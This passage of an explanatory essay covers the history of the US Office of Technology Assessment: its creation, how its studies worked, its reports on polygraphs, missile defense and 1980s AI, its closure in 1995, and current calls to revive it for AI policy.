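# The US Office of Technology Assessment and Calls to Revive It for AI

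## What was the Office of Technology Assessment and how did it work?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency of the US Congress that studied the likely effects of new technologies and set out lawmakers' options for responding. It opened in early 1974 and closed on September 29, 1995, after Congress stopped its funding. By October 2026, members of both parties were working on legislation to rebuild it, according to Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). AI is a main reason. Kate Kohn's *I Want My OTA* (2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, as saying "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress". Kohn worries that AI companies, whose lobbyists already carry draft bills around Capitol Hill, will supply that knowledge if nobody else does. Both essays were published by the Federation of American Scientists and argue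 for reviving the OTA.

A congressional agency needs a law that authorizes it and a separate appropriation each year to fund it. In 1995 Congress stopped funding OTA but did not repeal its authorization. The section that creates the office is still in PolicyRisk's copy of the US Code, at Title 2, §472. Congress could therefore restart OTA by funding it and appointing a new governing board.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

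In the early 1960s federal spending on research was climbing, and many of the people who could explain it to Congress worked for the president or hoped to receive the money. Senator Edward Bartlett, an Alaska Democrat, introduced a bill for a congressional science office in August 1963, complaining that committees too often took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". That December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), he also protested that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress. His bill never reached the floor.

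The House moved more slowly but got further. Its science committee set up a subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, which began hearings in October 1963. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) reports that Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, told the subcommittee that the executive branch's work had outgrown Congress's ability to deal with it. In a 1964 study, staff nevertheless advised against a new agency. They concluded that Congress should make better use of the National Academy of Sciences and hire more technically trained staff (Kunkle, 1995).

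Daddario was also concerned about pollution and other side effects of technical progress. His subcommittee's report of October 17, 1966 was the first to use the term "technology assessment", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day* (2009). The term meant a study of a technology's probable good and bad effects, made early enough to inform policy. A 1969 National Academy of Sciences report, quoted at length in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020), described the choice as whether to advance technology with or without adequate thought about its consequences, not whether to abandon it.

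Critics still saw the idea as regulation, and some in industry called it "technology harassment". In 1970 the economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to work out the direct and indirect effects of a technology, even one from the past. He thought Congress should instead charge polluters a fee and leave the rest to the market. Daddario replied that assessment would inform Congress and not regulate anyone. That was a fair answer to industry, but it did not address Ruff's doubt that anyone could make such forecasts.

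Supporters increasingly presented the bill as a way to strengthen Congress against the executive branch. In February 1972, Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House that "we in the Congress are constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Opponents asked why Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004), could not do the work. Mosher answered that GAO examined programs after the fact, while the new office would look ahead.

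An amendment then settled who would control the office. The original bill put four presidential appointees on the governing board, alongside four members of Congress, the heads of two congressional agencies and the director. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, reckoned that this gave the president a majority of seven to four. The House adopted his amendment, which made the board all-congressional, and passed the bill 256 to 118, with Republicans almost evenly split. Kunkle concludes that the wish for advice independent of the president mattered more to the bill's passage than worry about technology, and the Brooks amendment is good evidence for that. Congress had created an early-warning office largely because it wanted its own experts on call, and OTA spent its first years divided between giving early warnings and answering Congress's requests.

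### What the 1972 Act set up

President Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act on October 13, 1972. Under the act, OTA's basic function was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The staff had to identify those impacts, trace cause and effect where they could, look for other technologies or programs that would reach the same goal, compare the alternatives, and identify where more data were needed. Congress would use the results as one factor in its decisions.

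The Technology Assessment Board governed the office. It had six senators and six representatives, plus the director as a nonvoting member. Each chamber's members were split evenly between the parties, so neither party could outvote the other. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The Board set OTA's policies and appointed the director to a six-year term, but could remove the director sooner.

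A Technology Assessment Advisory Council provided OTA with outside expertise. The Board picked ten of its members from the public, and the other two were the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that answers questions from members of Congress. The council was weaker than it might appear, since it had no duty to review OTA's work unless the Board asked.

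Only a committee chair, the Board, or the director in consultation with the Board could request a study. A chair could act alone, for the committee's senior minority member, or for a majority of the committee. Mosher defended the restriction by arguing that these would be large studies of major decisions already before a committee.

The Board could issue subpoenas by majority vote, and executive agencies had to hand over information when OTA asked for it. The subpoena power apparently went unused. In the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, former OTA assistant director Peter Blair said this was because many Board members also chaired standing committees, so they could pressure a reluctant agency themselves and issue a committee subpoena if necessary.

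The Act also forbids OTA to operate laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. OTA's staff worked from published research, agency data and other people's experiments. Congress never repealed the Act, so the ban would apply to a revived office unless Congress amended it.

### How a study worked

Most studies began with conversations between OTA staff and committee aides, and sometimes the OTA staff suggested the idea. The committee chair then sent a formal request. To keep requests from becoming too partisan, OTA required the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a sympathetic history of the office. OTA received far more requests than it could take. Its managers considered whether they had the staff, whether they could add anything useful, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. They wrote proposals for the requests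 they selected, and the Board voted on each proposal and its budget.

After a study was approved, a project director and a small team took over. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* reports that about 40 percent of the research staff held temporary posts and 58 percent of the researchers had doctorates. The temporary posts let OTA hire specialists for a particular study.

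The team recruited an advisory panel of technical experts and people with a stake in the outcome, and it looked for members who disagreed. The panel for a 1993 study of drug development, for example, brought together economists, activists and drug company officials. Panels usually met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticize drafts. OTA did not ask them for a consensus. Blair explained in a 1994 talk, reprinted in the agency's *The OTA Legacy*, that Congress probably would not have asked for the study if agreement had been possible.

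Contractors analyzed data and wrote case studies, and workshops brought in more experts. In the early years, contractors also wrote many of the reports. Blair told Statecraft that committee staff found these reports too technical and too far removed from the decision at hand, so OTA staff took over more of the writing.

OTA then sent a draft out for review, sometimes to as many as a hundred readers. The director approved the final version and sent it to the Board, which had to authorize its release. By authorizing release, the Board certified that OTA had consulted the relevant interests and obtained outside review, but it did not endorse the contents. Blair recalled a Board member who voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its options.

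The requesting committee received the full report, every member of Congress received a summary, and the public could usually read both. Reports set out policy options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, instead of making recommendations. According to Blair, only the first assessment made recommendations, and OTA soon saw that as a mistake.

According to Blair, a typical assessment took 18 to 24 months and had direct costs of about $500,000, while *The Assessment Process* gives one to two years. The Congressional Research Service found no data that would settle the matter and repeats the usual figure of 18 months to two years. Critics complained that assessments took so long that reports arrived after the decision.

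OTA was small for an office with such a wide remit. Its appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995. Adjusted for inflation, it peaked in 1992 at $35.1 million in 2019 dollars, so the budget was already shrinking in real terms before the final fight over OTA's funding. Congress capped staff employees at 130 from fiscal year 1978, 139 in 1984 and 143 from 1985 onward. Temporary researchers brought the working total to about 200. OTA also relied heavily on outsiders, though estimates of how many vary widely. OTA counted nearly 5,000 panelists and workshop participants a year, while The New Atlantis puts the number of outside experts at perhaps 2,000.

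### Four directors

Daddario, who had left the House after an unsuccessful run for governor, became the first director. He soon learned that his independence was limited. Senator Edward Kennedy, the Massachusetts Democrat who first chaired the Board, wanted a study of generic drugs to help his own health subcommittee. The plan had been to consult the advisory council before approving any study, but the council would not meet for another month. The Board approved the study without consulting it, and Daddario agreed.

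Committees continued to supply topics after that. In 1975 OTA's projects responded to 29 letters of request from Congress, according to its annual report for that year. Harold Brown, the council's first chairman, left around the end of the year, dissatisfied that OTA was focusing on immediate problems and neglecting the long-term effects it was supposed to foresee. Kunkle attributes his resignation to the Board sidelining the council.

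The Board's involvement in staffing did more damage. Several members had placed their own aides inside OTA, which made it hard to argue that the staff worked for Congress as a whole. In May 1977, a few months after Kennedy returned as chairman, Daddario abruptly resigned. A Republican member quit the Board a week later, calling it Kennedy's "one-man operation". The Heritage Foundation's critical 1984 paper, *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, identifies Representative Marjorie Holt of Maryland as the member who resigned that year over Kennedy's dominance. Press reports claimed that Kennedy had pushed Daddario out to make room for Ellis Mottur, a longtime Kennedy aide who worked at OTA. Mottur withdrew from consideration and later left OTA.

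It is still unclear whether Kennedy forced the resignation. Both men denied it. In a letter quoted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977*, Daddario wrote that he had "always planned to leave" once the first phase of the office's growth was over. The letter is weak evidence, since he might have written that either way, but he repeated the denial decades later, when he had less reason to be diplomatic. The placement of aides is much better established and was enough to make the accusation believable, and appropriators cut the budget.

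Russell Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware, took over OTA and ended Board members' control over staff jobs. Peterson recalled that one senator threatened to halve OTA's budget over the change, and that he replied he would rather have half the money and a credible organization. In a 1994 account, Blair confirmed that OTA stopped letting members' offices choose project staff and advisory panelists in the late 1970s, and called the change crucial to its reputation for objectivity.

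Peterson also tried to revive the early-warning role. With advice from more than 5,000 outsiders, his staff drew up a list of priorities for long-range study, from water supply to educational technology. The advisory council was enthusiastic, but committee chairs on the Board thought the list would compete for resources they wanted for their own requests. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, objected to a proposed study of population growth that discussed contraception. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half. His deputy later faulted him for letting environmental advocacy overwhelm objective analysis.

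John Gibbons, a physicist, directed OTA for about 14 years, and under him the office earned the trust of both parties. He stopped cost overruns, surveyed the committees every year about what they needed, and avoided partisan fights. Peterson had already put distance between the Board and the staff, and Gibbons stayed long enough to show that this worked. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defense, and OTA refused. The Associated Press called the office a "nonpartisan player" in a 1988 headline.

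Gibbons left in 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser. Roger Herdman, a former vice president of the Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center, succeeded him and ran OTA until it closed. Kunkle argued in 1995 that OTA's success had created a problem. OTA had won Congress's trust by answering the committees' questions and avoiding advocacy, but this had also made it look more like CRS, and OTA's opponents were proposing that CRS take over its work.

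## What did its reports find, and did they change what Congress did?

OTA put out about 750 publications, but only some were the long studies it became known for. The Congressional Research Service includes background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings in that figure, while The New Atlantis puts the number of book-length assessments at a few hundred. Two of OTA's best-known publications, a technical memorandum on lie detectors and a background paper on missile defense, were shorter. Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists keep OTA's publications online.

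### Lie detectors

Jack Brooks, whose amendment had kept presidential appointees off OTA's board, chaired the House Committee on Government Operations in 1983. That February, he and the committee's senior Republican, Frank Horton, asked OTA whether scientific evidence supported polygraph testing. The question became more urgent on March 11, when President Reagan authorized agencies to require polygraph tests in leak investigations and to penalize employees who refused. In October the administration announced that any agency could use the tests to screen people with access to highly classified information.

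The result was the Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983). A polygraph records breathing, cardiovascular activity and sweating. No bodily response is unique to lying, so the examiner has to infer deception by comparing reactions to different questions. Examiners in criminal cases mostly use the "control question" technique, which compares a suspect's reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other questions meant to provoke anxiety.

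OTA's team, led by a Boston University psychologist, gathered the existing research on this technique and kept 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards. Ten were field studies of real investigations. The other 14 were simulations, mostly with college students playing the suspects. The Office of Technology Assessment gave these averages, with the range across studies in parentheses:

| Result | Field studies | Simulations |
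|---|---|---|
| Guilty people correctly identified | 86.3% (70.6–98.6) | 63.7% (35.4–100) |
| Innocent people correctly identified | 76% (12.5–94.1) | 57.9% (32–91) |
| Innocent people judged deceptive | 19.1% (0–75) | 14.1% (2–50.7) |
| Guilty people judged truthful | 10.2% (0–29.4) | 10.4% (0–28.7) |

OTA counted the remaining tests, which were inconclusive, as failures. Leaving them out would have raised the accuracy rates. Because the results varied so much, OTA refused to give a single accuracy figure. It concluded that the test did better than chance in criminal investigations, but that its error rates "could be considered significant".

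OTA found only four relevant studies of polygraph screening, and none tested its accuracy for the uses the administration had in mind. The CIA said it had classified research supporting its own use of the polygraph, but OTA did not review that research.

OTA also pointed out a problem that better research would not remove. Suppose that a share *p* of the people tested are guilty, and that the test is right with probability *a* for guilty and innocent people alike. The chance that a person who fails the test is actually guilty is then

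*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

If 50 employees in 1,000 are guilty and the test is 95 percent accurate, it will flag about 47 guilty people and about 47 innocent ones. If only one employee in 1,000 is guilty, even a 99 percent accurate test will flag about ten innocent people for each guilty one. OTA called these examples hypothetical and noted that agencies might catch some errors through further checks. The National Security Agency said it had few false positives in practice and valued the test mainly for the admissions people made before and after it.

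The finding on screening has held up. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences also questioned the polygraph's validity, particularly for screening job applicants. In October 2006 the Department of Energy stopped using polygraphs to screen applicants and employees without specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007).

OTA's effect on legislation is harder to establish. The New Atlantis states that Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which strictly limits private employers' use of the test, "based in no small part" on OTA's findings. That is plausible, since the law restricts the kind of screening for which OTA had found so little support. But the law came five years after OTA's report, and it exempts federal agencies, which were what Brooks and Horton had asked about. Brooks's committee had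 also concluded in 1965 and again in 1976 that the evidence for the polygraph was inadequate. OTA gave a much better argument to members of Congress who were already skeptical.

### Missile defense

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan called for research toward a defense against Soviet nuclear missiles. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". OTA expected questions from Congress, so it hired Ashton Carter, an MIT physicist and former OTA employee who later became Secretary of Defense, to write a background paper. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a Heritage Foundation paper critical of OTA, pointed out that the work cost $29,700, just below the $30,000 that OTA's director could spend without the Board's approval. Background papers did not need the Board's approval for release either, and this one had no advisory panel.

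*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter 1984) examined lasers, particle beams and other weapons that would attack missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the rocket motors are still burning. Missiles in this phase are easier to destroy than the warheads they later release, and there are fewer of them. But the defender has very little time and must work from space.

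The Soviet Union could also shorten that time. Its large SS-18 missiles burned for about five minutes. Studies for the Pentagon had shown that a missile about the size of the American MX could finish burning in under a minute if it carried a quarter less payload. It would then burn out inside the atmosphere, where some beam weapons could not reach it. The Soviets could also attack the defending satellites, build more missiles, or rely more on bombers and cruise missiles.

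Nobody had yet built beam weapons that met the required specifications, even in a laboratory. Carter thought there was a separate and more basic problem in combining them into a reliable system that could withstand Soviet countermeasures at a tolerable cost. He judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense "so remote" that neither the public nor policymakers should count on it.

Some readers drew a broader conclusion than this from the paper. Carter called the case for less-than-perfect defenses controversial, and thought that older kinds of interceptor might be enough for modest goals. But according to Warner, former congressman John Anderson cited the paper in the *New York Times* to support the view that no strategic defense could work. Others treated the paper as OTA's official verdict, although according to its preface, a background paper was not a full assessment.

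The Defense Department said the paper contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". On June 4, 1984, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Taft IV asked OTA's director, John Gibbons, to withdraw it. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, retired Air Force general Glenn Kent and former Pentagon research chief William Perry. They praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it, and he took their advice.

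Warner objected that all three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defense, but gave evidence only for Townes, who had publicly opposed Reagan's program. A better objection to Kent was that he was not fully independent, although he may still have been right. Carter's introduction thanks him among the people who had helped with the paper.

Warner accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the program ahead of balanced analysis. Much of his evidence concerned people's associations. Carter, for instance, had co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the program. Warner reported that three groups of experts had found serious technical faults in the paper, but he didn't describe any of them, so his account gives readers little reason to doubt the paper's physics.

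His complaint about procedure was better founded. An Army official had warned Carter and his OTA supervisor that the draft contained sensitive material, and they published it without formal clearance. Warner called this a breach of national security. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to seek an FBI investigation, partly because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages in public. OTA's advisory council was also dissatisfied with the paper and told Gibbons not to publish anything similarly flawed.

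OTA followed with a full assessment in 1985. Carter sat on its advisory panel, alongside people from Bell Labs and Sandia National Laboratories, and Warner complained that the panel's critics of missile defense outnumbered its sympathizers by about four to one. The New Atlantis considers the assessment more thorough and balanced than Carter's paper, though it still offered supporters little hope. A third study, in 1988, concluded that the defense could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. The New Atlantis says this gave Democrats an argument for scaling back the program. They may well have wanted to cut it anyway.

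### Artificial intelligence and automation

Two House committees, worried about foreign competition and the restructuring of the telephone industry, asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine research on computers and communications. OTA's report, *Information Technology R&D* (1985), includes AI as one of four case studies, along with fiber optics, software engineering and computer architecture. For the AI study, OTA held a workshop in October 1983 with researchers from universities, industry and the military.

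The chapter *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* describes artificial intelligence as a field that was selling its first real products after about 25 years of research. Some programs let people question a database in ordinary English, and others helped factory robots see. Expert systems, which attracted the most interest, tried to reproduce a specialist's judgment. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists and turned their methods into "if-then" rules. This worked for narrow tasks that took a person between a few minutes and a few hours and needed no common sense. A system could handle fewer than 2,000 rules, and it was useless even in closely related fields.

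OTA thought these limits were fundamental. As a program's knowledge grew, the number of possible paths to a piece of information grew exponentially, so even fast computers slowed down. Researchers also had no good way to represent common sense, or to let a program revise its knowledge as it learned. A robot cart at Stanford could navigate a simple environment, but only at three to five meters an hour.

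Federal funding for AI had been roughly $27 million to $35 million a year, more than half of it from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA now planned to spend another $600 million over five years on AI and related hardware, to develop unmanned vehicles, assistants for combat pilots and systems to help commanders manage battles. OTA warned that success would require scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. It contrasted the program with the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing, which it regarded as mainly engineering problems.

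AI research was shorter of researchers than of money. In the three most marketable branches of AI, about 60 faculty members at the top universities produced about 30 PhDs a year, and half of them went into industry. OTA feared that commercial and military work would draw researchers away from basic questions, and that expensive failures would discredit the whole field.

OTA was right to warn about inflated expectations for AI. It quoted market forecasts that AI sales would rise from about $70 million in 1983 to between $2.5 billion and $8.5 billion by the early 1990s, but cautioned that enthusiasm for expert systems might be unfounded. The expert-systems boom collapsed in the late 1980s. OTA also doubted that Japan's "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers would meet all its goals, and the project did not meet them all.

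OTA was less successful at identifying where progress would come from. It gave machine learning a single paragraph, mostly about how a program might acquire and change its own rules. Today's leading AI systems instead learn from huge amounts of data. They also converse fluently in ordinary language, a goal that one researcher quoted in the chapter called "far off". OTA did expect AI to benefit from parallel processing, which runs many calculations at once, and modern AI depends on it. The chapter would have given a member of Congress in 1985 a good guide to the next five years, but little idea of how AI would eventually overcome the obstacles it described.

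OTA had already studied automation's effect on jobs in *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, an April 1984 report on employment, education and the workplace. In the 1985 chapter, it returned to the subject briefly, listing the replacement of people in skilled work and growing reliance on automated systems that might fail among AI's "profound" social implications. OTA also asked how much responsibility the creators of powerful technologies have for their social effects. It did not estimate how many jobs AI might replace or offer Congress options for dealing with the losses.

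### Other reports

OTA covered far more than weapons and computers. The table lists examples of its other work, with any effect or later use that the sources describe.

| Topic | What OTA reported | Effect or later use |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (1979) | Described the effects of nuclear attack | Supplied much of the technical information for a 1982 book by two senators calling for a nuclear freeze, according to Warner |
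| Electric power (1980s) | The system could cope with more competition if Congress moved carefully | Deregulation followed; Peter Blair told Statecraft that Congress "benefited enormously" |
| Air pollution (late 1980s) | Analyzed tradeoffs in carrying out the Clean Air Act | OTA staff modeled how proposed provisions would affect particular states, Blair told Statecraft |
| Drug development (1993) | Federal health laboratories had no mechanism to protect the public's investment in new drugs | Widely cited, according to The New Atlantis, which names no resulting law |
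| Social Security computers (1994) | A planned upgrade costing over $1 billion was sound, but needed a closer link to better service | Congress saved several hundred million dollars, according to The New Atlantis |
| Terrorism and weapons of mass destruction (1991–1993) | Examined counterterrorism technology and the spread of weapons | Members looked for the weapons reports after the 2001 anthrax attacks, a former OTA staffer told The New Atlantis |
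| Schools (early 1980s) | Information technology could improve education, but needed more research | The Office of Technology Assessment cited this work in its 1985 report; no effect on law documented |

Some OTA reports stayed in use for years. In publications from 2004 alone, The New Atlantis found references to OTA reports on AIDS, adult literacy, rural health care and digital copyright, among other subjects. It conceded that many other reports were forgettable or outdated.

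### How far can influence be measured?

The most direct evidence that OTA influenced Congress is a match between a report and a law. The New Atlantis finds a few, including matches for reports on polygraphs, displaced workers, trucking, defense spending after the Cold War and preventive health care. But committees usually requested studies on subjects they were already considering legislating on, so some reports would have preceded related laws even if nobody had read them. Counting matches can also understate OTA's influence, because it sometimes persuaded Congress to drop a bill or do nothing.

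Claims about savings have a similar weakness. In the Social Security case, the General Accounting Office had identified problems with the computer plan before Congress asked OTA for a second opinion. Congress used options that OTA supplied, but it is unclear how much Congress would have saved with the General Accounting Office's criticism alone.

Members of Congress gave conflicting accounts of OTA's usefulness. At a Senate hearing in March 1979, Representative Morris Udall, the Arizona Democrat who chaired OTA's board, defended the office, saying that "the usefulness of the OTA is clear". At the same hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service, Senator Jim Sasser of Tennessee, who chaired the subcommittee that funded OTA, relayed colleagues' complaints that its studies were mediocre and mostly ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust". Neither statement shows whether a particular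 report changed a decision.

Most congressional staff said in surveys that OTA's reports were useful, but The New Atlantis notes that nobody knows how many people read them. Blair told Statecraft that some staff on the requesting committees "devoured" the reports, while the offices of individual members used them less. This fits the view of the political scientist Bruce Bimber, quoted in The New Atlantis, that OTA seldom visibly changed votes and mainly helped committees frame issues and set their agendas. Such influence would be hard to detect because it shapes the questions a committee asks before there is a bill to compare with the report.

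## Why did Congress close the office, and what does it rely on instead?

OTA's work helping committees choose their questions was useful but hard to defend in a budget fight like the one it faced in 1995. Republicans had won both chambers of Congress the previous November after promising to shrink the federal government, and they began with Congress's own budget. Senator Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, chaired the subcommittee that funds the legislative branch. It had to cut about $200 million, and Mack wanted to close OTA. OTA's director, Roger Herdman, offered to accept a smaller budget, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy newsletter. On June 8 the equivalent House subcommittee voted to eliminate the office anyway.

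### The votes of 1995

Ron Packard, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee, based his case for closing OTA on duplication. In floor remarks excerpted by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), he argued that CRS had a science division and GAO had scientific staff, and that they could take over any essential OTA work. He said OTA had "good, solid professionals" but had outgrown its usefulness and moved into areas beyond science.

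As a compromise, Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed moving OTA into CRS and cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million. His slogan, according to The Washington Spectator's *The Quiet Defunding of the OTA*, was "You don't cut the future." Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, supported him, pointing out that the plan would cut 50 of 190 jobs without losing the office's function.

The House voted on this plan three times in two days, as AIP's FYI reported in *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). On June 21 it voted 228 to 201 to substitute Houghton's plan for a more generous Democratic amendment. It then rejected the amended version, 213 to 214. Democrats accused the Republican leadership of ignoring two Democrats who were still trying to vote. After an uproar on the floor, the leadership agreed to throw out the result. On June 22 the House voted again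 and adopted the plan, 220 to 204, although Packard had told members that Speaker Newt Gingrich opposed it.

The Congressional Research Service's history of OTA wrongly describes the amendment as "not passed", though it also quotes a Senate report that refers to the amendment's adoption. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows that the House adopted it. The history cites the debate of June 21, so its author may have relied on the vote that the House discarded.

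Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, defended OTA on July 11. He argued that neither GAO nor CRS could easily absorb its specialized work. GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, CRS was busy answering members' requests, and both were likely to lose money or gain duties. Inouye also described in the Congressional Record a 1991 study of adolescent health that he had helped request. OTA had found very little evidence that the prevention programs he and his colleagues had promoted were working, and he thought this was exactly the kind of news Congress needed.

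The Senate's appropriators rejected the House plan to keep OTA and voted to close it. On July 20 Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, tried to save the office with a floor amendment that would have given it $15 million taken from GAO and other legislative agencies. Two conservative Republicans, Orrin Hatch of Utah and Charles Grassley of Iowa, spoke for the amendment. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, spoke against it and called OTA "a luxury". The Senate killed the amendment 54 to 45, as AIP's FYI reported in *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995).

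House and Senate negotiators agreed to close OTA before the end of July. They accepted Reid's view that it was a luxury, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report by COSSA, an association of social science organizations. President Clinton vetoed Congress's funding bill in October, objecting that Congress should not fund itself before finishing other budget business. He signed an identical bill on November 19, seven weeks after OTA had closed.

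### Why OTA?

Closing OTA saved a small amount of money. Packard told the House in September that the final bill cut the legislative branch by $205.7 million, or 8.6 percent. OTA accounted for about a tenth of that cut. Its budget was less than 0.01 percent of the federal deficit, which was roughly $238 billion.

Neither plan to save OTA would have increased total spending, because Houghton's took the money from the Library of Congress and Hollings's took it from GAO and other agencies. Edward Kennedy pointed out that by the time of the Senate vote, the size of the budget was no longer in dispute. But closing OTA would still let members tell voters that Congress had abolished one of its own agencies. Hollings accused his colleagues of wanting a "Brownie point" for their political résumés. Reid came close to agreeing when he argued that if senators could not cut this agency, they could not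 cut anything.

Bruce Bimber similarly concluded in *The Death of an Agency* (1998) that Congress picked OTA for closure because of its "tiny budget, low political visibility, and absent constituency". GAO was big enough to bargain, and it accepted a 25 percent cut with two years to make it. GAO's first-year cut of $75 million was more than three times OTA's entire budget, so Republicans were not cutting only for show. But they also refused a smaller OTA that would have cost nothing extra, and symbolism explains that refusal better than savings do.

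Packard's argument about duplication had some merit. Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, thought OTA did good work but that Congress had let several agencies develop the same capacity and now had to cut one. Mack held up an OTA report on estimates of national health spending and asked, reasonably, what it had to do with technology. But the agencies differed more than Packard suggested. Grassley told the Senate that only 4 percent of GAO's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, and that GAO relied on OTA for technical material. Even the Senate committee that voted to close OTA considered its methods and purposes "quite different" from those of CRS, and warned that a merger would harm CRS. Cutting GAO by a quarter also made little sense if it was going to take over OTA's work.

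Mack and Reid also complained that OTA had never studied the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator that Congress had canceled in 1993. Hollings replied that committees had to request a study, and that the chairmen favored the project and did not want one. He excused OTA's staff but conceded a serious weakness in the office's design, since a chair could protect a favorite project from scrutiny by not requesting a study.

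OTA had lost some supporters because its reports were slow. Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, complained about the slow reports in March 1995, though he praised some of the long-term studies. OTA's defenders answered that its staff could also work quickly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, OTA staff briefed members within days, drawing on counterterrorism studies they had finished in 1991 and 1992. Slowness was a good reason to reform OTA but a weaker one to close it, and Herdman was already trying to speed up its work.

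Evidence is mixed on whether perceived bias contributed to the closure. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, said in 1988 that OTA was "obsessed" with discrediting missile defense. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked at OTA, told CSRL (2026), an advocacy group founded by Ralph Nader, that the office's prominent work on the subject was part of what got it into trouble. But Morgan had emphasized in an article published a week after OTA was cut from the legislative budget in 1995 that the office was small and "got lost in the dust" of a rush to downsize. The floor debates fit his earlier account better. Hollings said that nobody had criticized the quality of OTA's work, and Packard, Reid and Bennett all praised it.

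Some members of Congress may have suspected OTA of bias without saying so. The New Atlantis concluded in 2004 that belief in OTA's bias was the most significant reason Republicans opposed bringing it back. That belief may be a weaker explanation for the original decision to close the office.

Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists offers a simpler explanation, that too few members ever used OTA. She borrows a test from David Cash, William Clark and their colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice affects decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. She thinks OTA was credible and legitimate but never became salient, meaning relevant to what most members needed at the time. Reid's speech supports her view. He said that OTA had produced 50 major reports in the previous year while CRS had produced 11,000, and that senators' staffs depended on CRS.

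"Lack of demand" is too strong, though, because committees asked for more studies than OTA could carry out, and a majority of the House voted to keep the office. Ordinary members could not request studies, so the demand came mostly from committees, and many members could approve of OTA without missing it much.

### The price of neutrality

OTA deliberately avoided taking sides. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber argues that experts' political strategies depend on the structure of the institutions they serve. An adviser in the executive branch can prosper by pleasing one president. OTA worked for many committees and both parties, any of which could hurt it, so neutrality was its safest strategy.

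Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*, an essay skeptical of reviving OTA, argues that the office's neutrality left it with few enemies but no constituency to fight for it. It suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. The first claim fits the votes of 1995, when OTA had many admirers but Gingrich's side suffered no obvious political harm from closing it. The second is doubtful. Democrats were the party most likely to adopt OTA, since they had dominated Congress for most of its existence, but they had just lost power. A partisan OTA would also have struggled to win over Hatch and Grassley.

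Richard Sclove, an advocate of public participation in technology policy, argued in a 2010 report quoted by the Congressional Research Service that OTA contributed to a misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective. Deciding which effects to study, which options to compare and what counts as a serious harm involves value judgments. The polygraph study illustrates this, because research can estimate how many innocent people will fail a test but can't determine how many wrongful accusations are acceptable in order to catch a spy.

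Sclove also faulted OTA for having no way to include the informed views of ordinary citizens. One former staff member called that charge "outrageous" because OTA consulted so many people. Another, Fred Wood, conceded that the participants were mostly organized interest groups and were sometimes not balanced. Sclove's criticism had little to do with the closure, since members of Congress in 1995 were not complaining about the philosophy of objectivity. It matters more for a successor, because evenly balanced panels and lists of options can make value judgments easier to see but cannot remove them.

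### GAO inherits the work

The House committee that closed OTA expected GAO, CRS, the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private organizations to supply anything Congress still needed. Congress turned to the National Academies more often at first, but its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. As the engineer Jon Peha argued in 2006, the Academies also differ from OTA in that they usually bring experts together to agree on a recommendation, while many members of Congress want to see the options and choose for themselves.

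GAO had to build its capacity for technology assessment gradually. In 2001 appropriators told it to spend up to $500,000 on a pilot assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control, and GAO chose to examine biometrics, which identify people by physical features such as fingerprints. It combined its usual audit procedures with two meetings of outside experts, who numbered 35 in total, and published the result in November 2002. It published a study of cybersecurity in 2004.

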